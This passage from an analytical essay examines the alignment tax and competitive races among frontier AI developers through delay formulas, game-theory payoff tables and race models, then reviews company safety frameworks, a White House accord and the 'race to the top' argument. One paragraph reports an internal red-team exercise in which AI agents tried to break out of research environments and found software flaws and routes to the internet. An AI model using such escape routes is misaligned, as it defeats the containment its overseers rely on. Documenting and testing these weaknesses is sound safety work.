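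min(0.5 × T, 2 years)

to finish first. A three-month lead is then enough only if the reckless project takes less than six months. A 12-month lead is enough for a project of up to two years, and for anything over four years the careful team needs a head start of two years.

Yudkowsky's estimate is a judgement, and he made it before language models became the main route to advanced AI. The 2026 delays don't refute it. Anthropic's six-week delay is much less than 50 percent of the time it takes to develop a frontier model, but it came on top of safety work already in the schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI also claim only that they met the standard they set for their next model, not that their pauses were long enough to align an AGI.

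Leike warns that human feedback will stop working on the hardest tasks, which is a reason to expect longer delays. Developers would then need AI systems to help people evaluate answers, and the infrastructure to do this well was still under development when Leike wrote. A developer that has to invent a method first can't reuse an old pipeline and might wait years.

The delay probably won't grow smoothly. Owen Cotton-Barratt's post "AI safety tax dynamics" (2024) treats the tax as something that changes as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI's rules show how the tax can rise in steps. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools and required its strictest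 security. Many jobs then had to stop until they met the new standard.

When the tax rises in steps, the average delay is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose safety work delays three successive models by two, two and 20 weeks. The average is eight weeks, short enough for a developer with a three-month lead to stay ahead. But the third delay is much longer than the lead, and it comes with the most capable model, where skipping the work would be most dangerous.

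How much delay to plan for is also a matter of judgement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers must slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, has co-written a more ambitious roadmap called *AI 2040*. Lawfare describes it as a set of recommendations for delaying superintelligence, in which the United States and China become highly transparent about their AI research. *AI 2040* describes in detail how a policy might work in practice, which can expose a plan that makes no sense. But the writers of a scenario choose its dates, so the dates shouldn't count as measurements of how long alignment takes.

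### Whether AI can shorten the delay

The main reason for optimism is that AI systems may do much of the safety work. Leike considers two cases. In the first, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment research. In his example, a 1,000 percent tax raises the cost of that research from 1 percent of the next model's development cost to only 11 percent. He thinks a tax ten times larger could sometimes be acceptable too. That would raise the figure to 101 percent, so the research would cost about as much as developing the model itself. In the second case, researchers find a method that works for models of any capability. They pay for the discovery once, and later models don't have to wait for a new one.

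This arithmetic is about money, and spending more saves time only if the work can be done in parallel. Leike warns that the time-to-deployment tax still matters. If alignment research falls behind, developers would have to slow down or pause together, which he expects to be very difficult to coordinate.

OpenAI's September pause is a small example of AI speeding up safety work. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. All this happened within 11 days. People guided the work by giving the agents code and hints, and OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how long the same search would have taken without AI.

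Automation helps less than its speed suggests if some of the work still needs people. When AI does a share p of the work s times faster, a delay D shrinks to

D × [(1 − p) + p/s]

If safety work would take six months and AI can do 80 percent of it ten times faster, the delay falls to about 1.7 months. The remaining 20 percent still takes 1.2 months, however fast the AI becomes.

If AI doubles the pace of capability research everywhere, rivals can close a three-month gap in a month and a half. The developer in the example, which has cut its delay from six months to 1.7 months, would still lose its lead. It would be better off if it alone had become faster, because its lead would then grow. Either way, for a developer in a close race to do the safety work without losing its lead, AI has to speed up safety research considerably more than it speeds up everything else.

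There is some reason to fear the opposite, because AI makes the fastest progress on tasks where a computer can check the result. Business Standard describes how Claude Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits by repeatedly proposing a design and receiving an automatic score, with no human input between rounds. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast also concerned well-specified tasks. Some safety work is like this, including the search for security holes, since a test can show whether an agent reached the internet. Finding out whether a capable model is honest with its overseers is much harder to score automatically, and Leike expects present techniques to fail on this kind of problem.

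Developers can partly make up for this by letting safety researchers use new models first. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day waiting period, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new secure systems before other jobs. A two-week head start helps researchers find flaws in the new model, but it is probably too short for them to invent a new way of aligning its successor.

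## Working out whether competing developers will bear the cost

Whether a developer bears the alignment tax depends on what it would gain by skipping the safety work, what it would lose in a disaster, and how it expects rivals to behave. Models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can combine these factors into a prediction. The predictions are unreliable because most of the models' inputs are guesses. The models are more useful for working out which facts would change a developer's decision.

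### Two developers and a payoff table

Suppose two equally able developers are building the same technology. If they finish together, each earns 60. Otherwise the winner earns 100 and the loser 20. A careless developer, which skips the safety work, always beats a careful one. But each careless developer independently adds a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

Two careful developers tie and earn 60 each. If only one is careless, it earns 100 and its careful rival earns 20, provided disaster is avoided. The chance of that is 80 percent, so the careless developer can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80 and the careful one 0.8 × 20 = 16. If both are careless, they tie again, but the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent, so each can expect 0.64 × 60 = 38.4.

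| What one developer can expect | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 60 | 16 |
| If it is careless | 80 | 38.4 |

Each developer expects to do better by skipping the safety work, whatever its rival does. If the rival does the work, skipping it yields 80 instead of 60, and if the rival skips it, 38.4 instead of 16. Both developers therefore skip it, which creates a 36 percent chance of disaster and leaves each expecting 38.4, when each could have had 60 if both had done the work.

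Being careless rather than careful gains a developer 20 if its rival is careful and 22.4 if its rival is careless. A penalty above 22.4 therefore makes care the better choice whatever the rival does, provided a careless developer always pays it. If nobody can collect the penalty after a disaster, it has to exceed 35. At 35, a careless developer with a careless rival expects 0.64 × (60 − 35) = 16, the same as it would get by being careful.

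Now suppose each careless developer adds a 50 percent chance of disaster:

| What one developer can expect | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 60 | 10 |
| If it is careless | 50 | 15 |

Mutual care is now stable, because a developer that abandons it alone drops from 60 to 50. But mutual carelessness is also stable, because a developer that turns careful alone drops from 15 to 10. (Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium.) Each developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With these payoffs, it should be careful if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will be.

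By the same arithmetic, mutual care becomes stable once each careless developer adds more than a 40 percent chance of disaster, and mutual carelessness stops being stable once each adds more than 67 percent. Below 40 percent, each developer would break a promise to be careful even if it were sure the other would keep it. Between 40 and 67 percent, developers might keep such a promise if they could check on each other.

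Some industry leaders talk as if they were in that middle range. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. The evidence is weak, since a chief executive loses nothing by saying this while no such pause is on offer.

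### How much safety a leader can afford

Real developers are rarely equally capable. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety a leader can choose without losing the race when the others are close behind. In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

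A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can accept second place, which is worth s(1 − e).
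- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ.

The follower accepts second place as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. In effect, the leader buys safety out of its lead.

A lead of 0.2, for example, is a fifth of the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety and lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

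If we assume that a developer can delay for safety no longer than its lead, we are assuming an enmity of 1. When enmity is lower, a follower has less to gain by overtaking and would have to take extra risk to do it, so the leader can delay for longer than its lead.

The formula also implies that two tied teams take no precautions. That is too pessimistic about AI companies, which ran filters and monitors in 2026 even when their best public models were nearly tied. Customers, the law and the companies' own wishes give them reasons for caution that the formula leaves out.

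To find the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these results for μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
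| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But an extra team can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 percent. Under those conditions, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

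The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. It is more dangerous when each team knows its own capability, and usually more dangerous still when teams share that knowledge, because a leader that can see a close follower has to cut corners to stay ahead. But sharing can help if enmity and μ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, it lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent.

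When AI developers can watch what their rivals do and respond, knowing about each other's progress can help them hold back. The model leaves this out because each team chooses its safety level only once, so its results don't show that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

### When developers can watch and respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (paused) to 1 (as fast as possible). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' maximum. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. It can then happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

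Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. Firms can race, which means going at full speed, or pace, which means advancing together at speed g. The disaster rate from racing, λ, determines which of these is stable:

| Disaster rate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
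| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of slowing down. If the danger is below this limit, racing is worth the risk even for the two firms together. The upper limit is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. A firm will slow down alone only if the danger exceeds this limit.

As an invented example, let α be 0.4, β 0.35 and g 0.5 per year. The limits are then 0.025 and 0.2, or roughly a 2.5 percent and an 18 percent chance of disaster per year. When the risk falls between these limits, both firms would be better off pacing, yet they may race anyway. The range is wide because β is nearly as large as α, so most of what a firm gains from progress is its rival's loss.

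In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader would lose only 1.5 percent of its expected profit by slowing down when its rival won't, but that is enough to make it race. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But faster safety research alone doesn't rule out racing, even when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as the firms can advance.

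Pacing is harder to begin when one firm is ahead, because the leader has to slow down or pause until the follower catches up before the two can advance together. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader uses its lead to work on safety but still finishes first, whereas here it gives up all of its lead. If capability is already too far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, the leader prefers to race forever, so firms that want to pace each other have to start before then.

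A firm's most capable models may also be hidden inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between the time a firm develops a model and the time it releases it, which is when its rival finds out. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unseen for the whole lag, and its rival can't undo the resulting lead. For the invented example, with a discount rate of 10 percent a year, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last:

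| Disaster rate per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 2% | None, because the firms race anyway |
| 3% | 4.5 months |
| 5% | 21 months |
| 10% | 5.3 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

When firms think a disaster is unlikely, a few months of secrecy can therefore be enough to prevent pacing. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic kept Mythos hidden for about two months. A lag that long would be acceptable in every row except the first, but neither those rates nor the profit figures come from real companies.

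Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works within the company. The evaluator shortens the lag only if rivals learn what it finds, so reporting to the company alone isn't enough.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent. Each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops. The danger ends once both have stopped, though they keep earning from what they have built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from continuing alone, the race can't go on forever. Once the danger outweighs that gain, a firm can stop safely because its rival will see it stop and prefer to stop too.

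Competition still leads firms to accept much more risk before they stop. In one example, two firms that split the market evenly regardless of progress stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.3. If their shares depend on which firm is ahead, they may continue until it reaches 0.8.

When news that a firm has stopped arrives too slowly, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster news rules this out but gives each firm a reason to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Firms must also trust each other to be rational. If each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

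These models support making AI development more visible, but only where firms can respond to what they see and the danger is large enough that they want to. If firms believe the danger is small, they will race even when they can see everything their competitors are doing.

### How much time a race takes away

Gan (2026) models the problem with dates and probabilities in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a developer that arrives later is less likely to win a commercial prize.

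If a common rule made every developer slow down by a month, nobody's chance of winning the prize would change. The delay would cost each developer only the usual discount for later profits, r, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. It would be worthwhile if it reduced the accumulated danger by more than that.

A developer acting alone needs a much larger reduction:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, κ is how much arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The first term is three times the discount because each of the three developers bears only a third of the loss its own speed causes, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The second term is the incentive to compete for the prize. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the total is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent, or 33 times the level that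 justifies a delay under a common rule.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

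The common rule begins as an almost complete halt. Takeoff still finishes because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over 69 months. A government that would accept only a year's delay would get a much smaller benefit.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule achieves. But if the developers already count all the danger they add, the chance has already fallen to 33 percent, and removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The two causes reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores most of the harm it does is also freer to compete for the prize.

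These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent, which are judgements, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ so that this would be their best choice. The speed of the race is therefore an input, and the model produces that speed only if the contest is strong. The discount rate and the size of the prize are also assumptions.

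Halving κ lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent and lengthens takeoff to 29 months. If a full-speed race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The contest's average share of the improvement then falls from 65 to 44 percent. If a full-speed race carries less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, no value of κ fits. Discounting and the hazard externality alone would then make developers faster than Gan assumed, so the contest isn't needed to explain the race.

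Some of the results seem to depend less on exact numbers. If one developer alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. More developers also make the race worse: the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers and 81 percent with four.

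More safety research alone has a limited effect in a race, because developers respond by speeding up. If every developer uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. If a common rule also applies to them, it falls to 4.1 percent.

Developers would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately, since nobody could get ahead. Actual open releases come late and leave much out, and they reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

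### A race in the laboratory

All of these models assume that developers calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually choose. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum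 of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before collecting any data, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

The other findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data and are more likely to find some by chance. The clearest finding was that players tended to imitate their opponents. A player's odds of playing unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just done so.

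The result in the title is much weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to playing unsafe, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe, the same estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to continue. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people played unsafe more or less often when the maximum risk was higher than 10 percent.

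The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when carelessness endangers everyone. Online participants also aren't much like company boards. Still, the imitation effect fits the models in which each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and it suggests that one careless competitor could make others careless too.

### Whether the assumptions hold

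The payoff table gives the loser very little. Suppose instead that the winner earns 70 and the loser 50, and that each careless developer creates a 20 percent risk. Against a careful rival, carelessness then yields 56 and care yields 60. Against a careless rival, carelessness yields 38.4 and care yields 40. Both developers would choose care without any penalty, although the danger is the same as before.

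How much the winner takes is therefore one of the most important facts to establish. Gan's baseline is already milder than winner-take-all, giving a developer that arrives a year before two tied rivals a 55 percent chance of the prize. Being first doesn't yet seem to bring a lasting advantage, because customers can easily switch between closely matched models. That would change in a future like Kokotajlo's fast scenario, where a short lead becomes decisive. The reward for arriving first would then be greatest when the most dangerous systems appear.

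The table also assumes that customers don't care about safety. Gan, too, leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs. Suppose customers pay a careful developer a bonus, but only if there is no disaster. At a 20 percent risk, the bonus has to exceed 20 to make care worthwhile against a careful rival. Against a careless one, it has to exceed 28, because 0.8 × (20 + 28) = 38.4.

A bonus of 28 is almost half of what each developer earns in a tie, and customers are unlikely to pay that much for safety they can't see. So a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the safest developer to win its customers, depends on which safety measures customers notice.

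Finally, the models assume that everyone agrees about the risk, but people disagree widely. Gan takes 75 percent as the top of his range. He cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates refer to different events, but a disagreement this large would matter even if they referred to the same one.

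Suppose one developer in the table believes that each careless developer adds a 50 percent chance of disaster, and the other believes it adds only 10 percent. Against a careful rival, the optimistic developer expects 90 if it skips the safety work and 60 if it does the work, so it skips it. The worried developer would do the work if its rival did. But it knows its rival won't, so it expects 15 if it skips the work and 10 if it does it, and it skips the work too. The worried developer now estimates the chance of disaster at 75 percent.

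So one optimist is enough to make both developers careless, and persuading the other that the danger is serious won't help. A penalty can work even if the developers disagree about the risk, but it has to be larger. A developer that sees no danger gains 40 by being careless, whatever its rival does. In this example, a penalty above 40 would therefore make care the better choice for both developers, even one that thinks the safety work is pointless, as long as any careless developer is certain to pay it.

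## Checking what developers have borne voluntarily

Frontier developers have promised to do a good deal of safety work that no law required when they made the promise. At least 12 companies have published or announced a frontier safety framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A framework describes how the company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Four questions help to judge whether such a promise would survive a close race:

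- What triggers it? A promise to act once a model is dangerous is only as good as the test for danger.
- What does it cost? A company that keeps a cheap promise may still break an expensive one.
- Who verifies it? If the company alone decides whether it has complied, rivals have little reason to trust the promise and match it.
- Does it lapse if a rival defects, meaning that the rival skips the same safety work?

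According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' safety frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests, and how much margin they leave between a worrying test result and the point where the company must act. Some provide for deleting a model's weights, while others provide only for a pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, whose system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train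 or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. This comparison draws on an analysis by Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*:

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a capability level before the safeguards for it are ready | Existing safeguards apply whatever rivals do; stronger ones apply if other companies adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
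| Cost | A pause in development and deployment until the safeguards are ready | Existing safeguards, a risk report every three to six months, and work towards published but non-binding goals |
| Verification | Mainly Anthropic itself | Mainly Anthropic itself, with outside review of risk reports in narrow circumstances |
| If a rival defects | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, under a clause in a footnote | Anthropic owes only the existing safeguards |

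Anthropic can therefore be expected to pause for stronger safeguards only when it is well ahead. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it couldn't meet its unconditional commitments.

The old promise was always less firm than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the post's LessWrong comments argues that the earlier text clearly presented the policy as unconditional,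 which makes the change massive. The critic has a point, because the main exception was in a footnote, where few people who relied on the promise would have looked for it.

The trigger also caused trouble. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway as a precaution. The old policy also gave it a reason to delay declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could force it to pause. Anthropic cited this perverse incentive as one of its reasons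 for the new version.

Cost largely explains which voluntary commitments survived. Anthropic found that it could protect its models against misuse for chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost, and it still promises to do so whatever its rivals do. The filters that provide much of this protection now add only about 1 percent to computing costs. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights is much harder to achieve, and Anthropic turned its commitment to provide it into a recommendation for the whole industry. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged the highest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

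So Anthropic kept its promise where the alignment tax was low and withdrew it where the tax was about to become high, as the argument about races predicts. Several years of good behaviour under a low tax are therefore weak evidence of what a developer will do when the tax is high.

The change also affects AI that automates AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. At that point, Anthropic is committed only to pursuing the goals in its own published roadmap. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests the new threshold may be close, although METR looked only at well-specified tasks.

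Anthropic did pause nine months after dropping the promise. It postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, although no rule obliged it to and Amodei thought the leading American companies were within a few months of one another. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy, and they would rather it state its limits honestly than make a promise it wouldn't keep. Even so, they were particularly concerned at first that dropping the promise would make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

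### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar exception. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the clause, which applies if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are.

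These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's old one, which a rival could trigger just by being on track to pass a capability threshold soon. But how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards still depends on the rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's scored 8, and a rival released a dangerous system with safeguards at 3. OpenAI would have to stay ahead of the rival, so it could drop to 4. If a still less careful company then released a system at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. It would have lost three-quarters of its original protection, even though it stayed more careful each time than the company it was responding to.

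OpenAI pays for the safeguards, and its own Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they are sufficient. The clause also applies only to safeguards, so OpenAI could comply fully and still develop models as fast as it liked.

Google DeepMind's condition is broader because it doesn't require a rival to have built a dangerous system first. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presents some measures as recommendations to the whole industry, and says that the company's adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols. All three companies revise these documents, so the terms in force may differ from those described here.

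A company can make an exception for careless rivals in good faith. In the earlier two-developer example, where each careless developer adds a 50 percent risk, a developer does better to abandon care once its rival has. A promise to be careful only while the rival is careful could therefore hold, and an unconditional promise would be harder to believe. But if each careless developer adds only a 20 percent risk, the conditional promise fails too, because each developer gains by breaking it first. The exceptions also require a company to know what its rivals are doing, and most of the relevant work is hidden from outsiders.

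### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with a June order in which Trump set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. With the accord, he endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing".

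The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for any sign of hacking, and make an internal team responsible for ensuring that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check the monitoring, and an independent board committee will oversee the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

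The accord has no penalties, and no particular capability or test result triggers a duty to stop. Trump described it as morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor settles on one testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The cost is mostly the salaries of the people who do the checking, plus whatever it takes to fix what they find.

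The accord improves on the company frameworks in one respect, because all six companies accepted the same four layers and none can claim to be the only one paying for an outside auditor. That should help with cheap measures, which companies are most likely to keep up even without a penalty for dropping them.

In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, since each developer still chooses how much computing power to spend on capability research and still gains as much by arriving early. Better audits could reduce the danger in other ways, but developers would respond by going faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, for example, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same pace, but only to 66 percent once they sped up. When Gan tries larger improvements, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.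 Writing the four layers into law, which the accord mentions as a possibility, would make them compulsory but would not change the incentive to race.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold. At the slow pace of a common rule, another month of delay reduces the danger by much less than a developer acting alone would require to justify waiting, so each signatory would speed up again.

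This conclusion is less secure than the one about the accord, because developers in Gan's model choose a pace once and never react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's models they do, and a joint slowdown can last if the danger is great enough and each firm soon finds out when the other speeds up. The accord's outside evaluators could provide that information, but the companies don't have to publish the findings.

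### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a "race to the top", a responsible company publishes safety techniques that others can use, attracts talented people its rivals also want, and gives the public enough information about risks to oversee the industry. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

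Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and that many joined because of a responsible practice at the company. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

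Competition for researchers could plausibly reward safety that customers won't pay for because they can't see it. AI researchers can judge a company's training methods or security far better than most customers can, and rivals compete hard to hire them. But Amodei is the only source for the pattern, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. A rival may also take an interest in a practice without adopting it, especially if the practice would delay its next model.

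The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of the first, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework commits the company to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. The commitment doesn't cover safeguards with a much higher alignment tax, so the race to the top will probably not extend to them.

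Similarly, in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic and its closest competitor made these promises within days of each other, without a law requiring them.

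Amodei admits that the race to the top strategy has a serious drawback. A company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it is in the lead, but a leading company also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the strategy still works from further back, though less well. In response, he points to Anthropic's record, including the revenue and parts of its commercial lead that it has given up.

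thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. That might be a good bargain if the top were high enough, but he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also turns Amodei's concession against him. If a company can raise standards from second place, it has less excuse for trying to be first.

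He has a smaller doubt about the recruitment story. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has reason to praise its safety practices, whether or not those practices decided their choice, so the companies that lose out may overestimate how much recruits care about them. He thinks this usually has good effects. But if companies are overestimating, the pressure could fade once rivals notice that they can hire just as well without the practices.

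Even if the race to the top is real, it may not make up for the extra speed. In Gan's model, going from two racing developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. All the developers in the model are alike, so this isn't an estimate of Anthropic's effect, but it gives an idea of how much a careful newcomer's example might have to achieve just to offset the extra competition.

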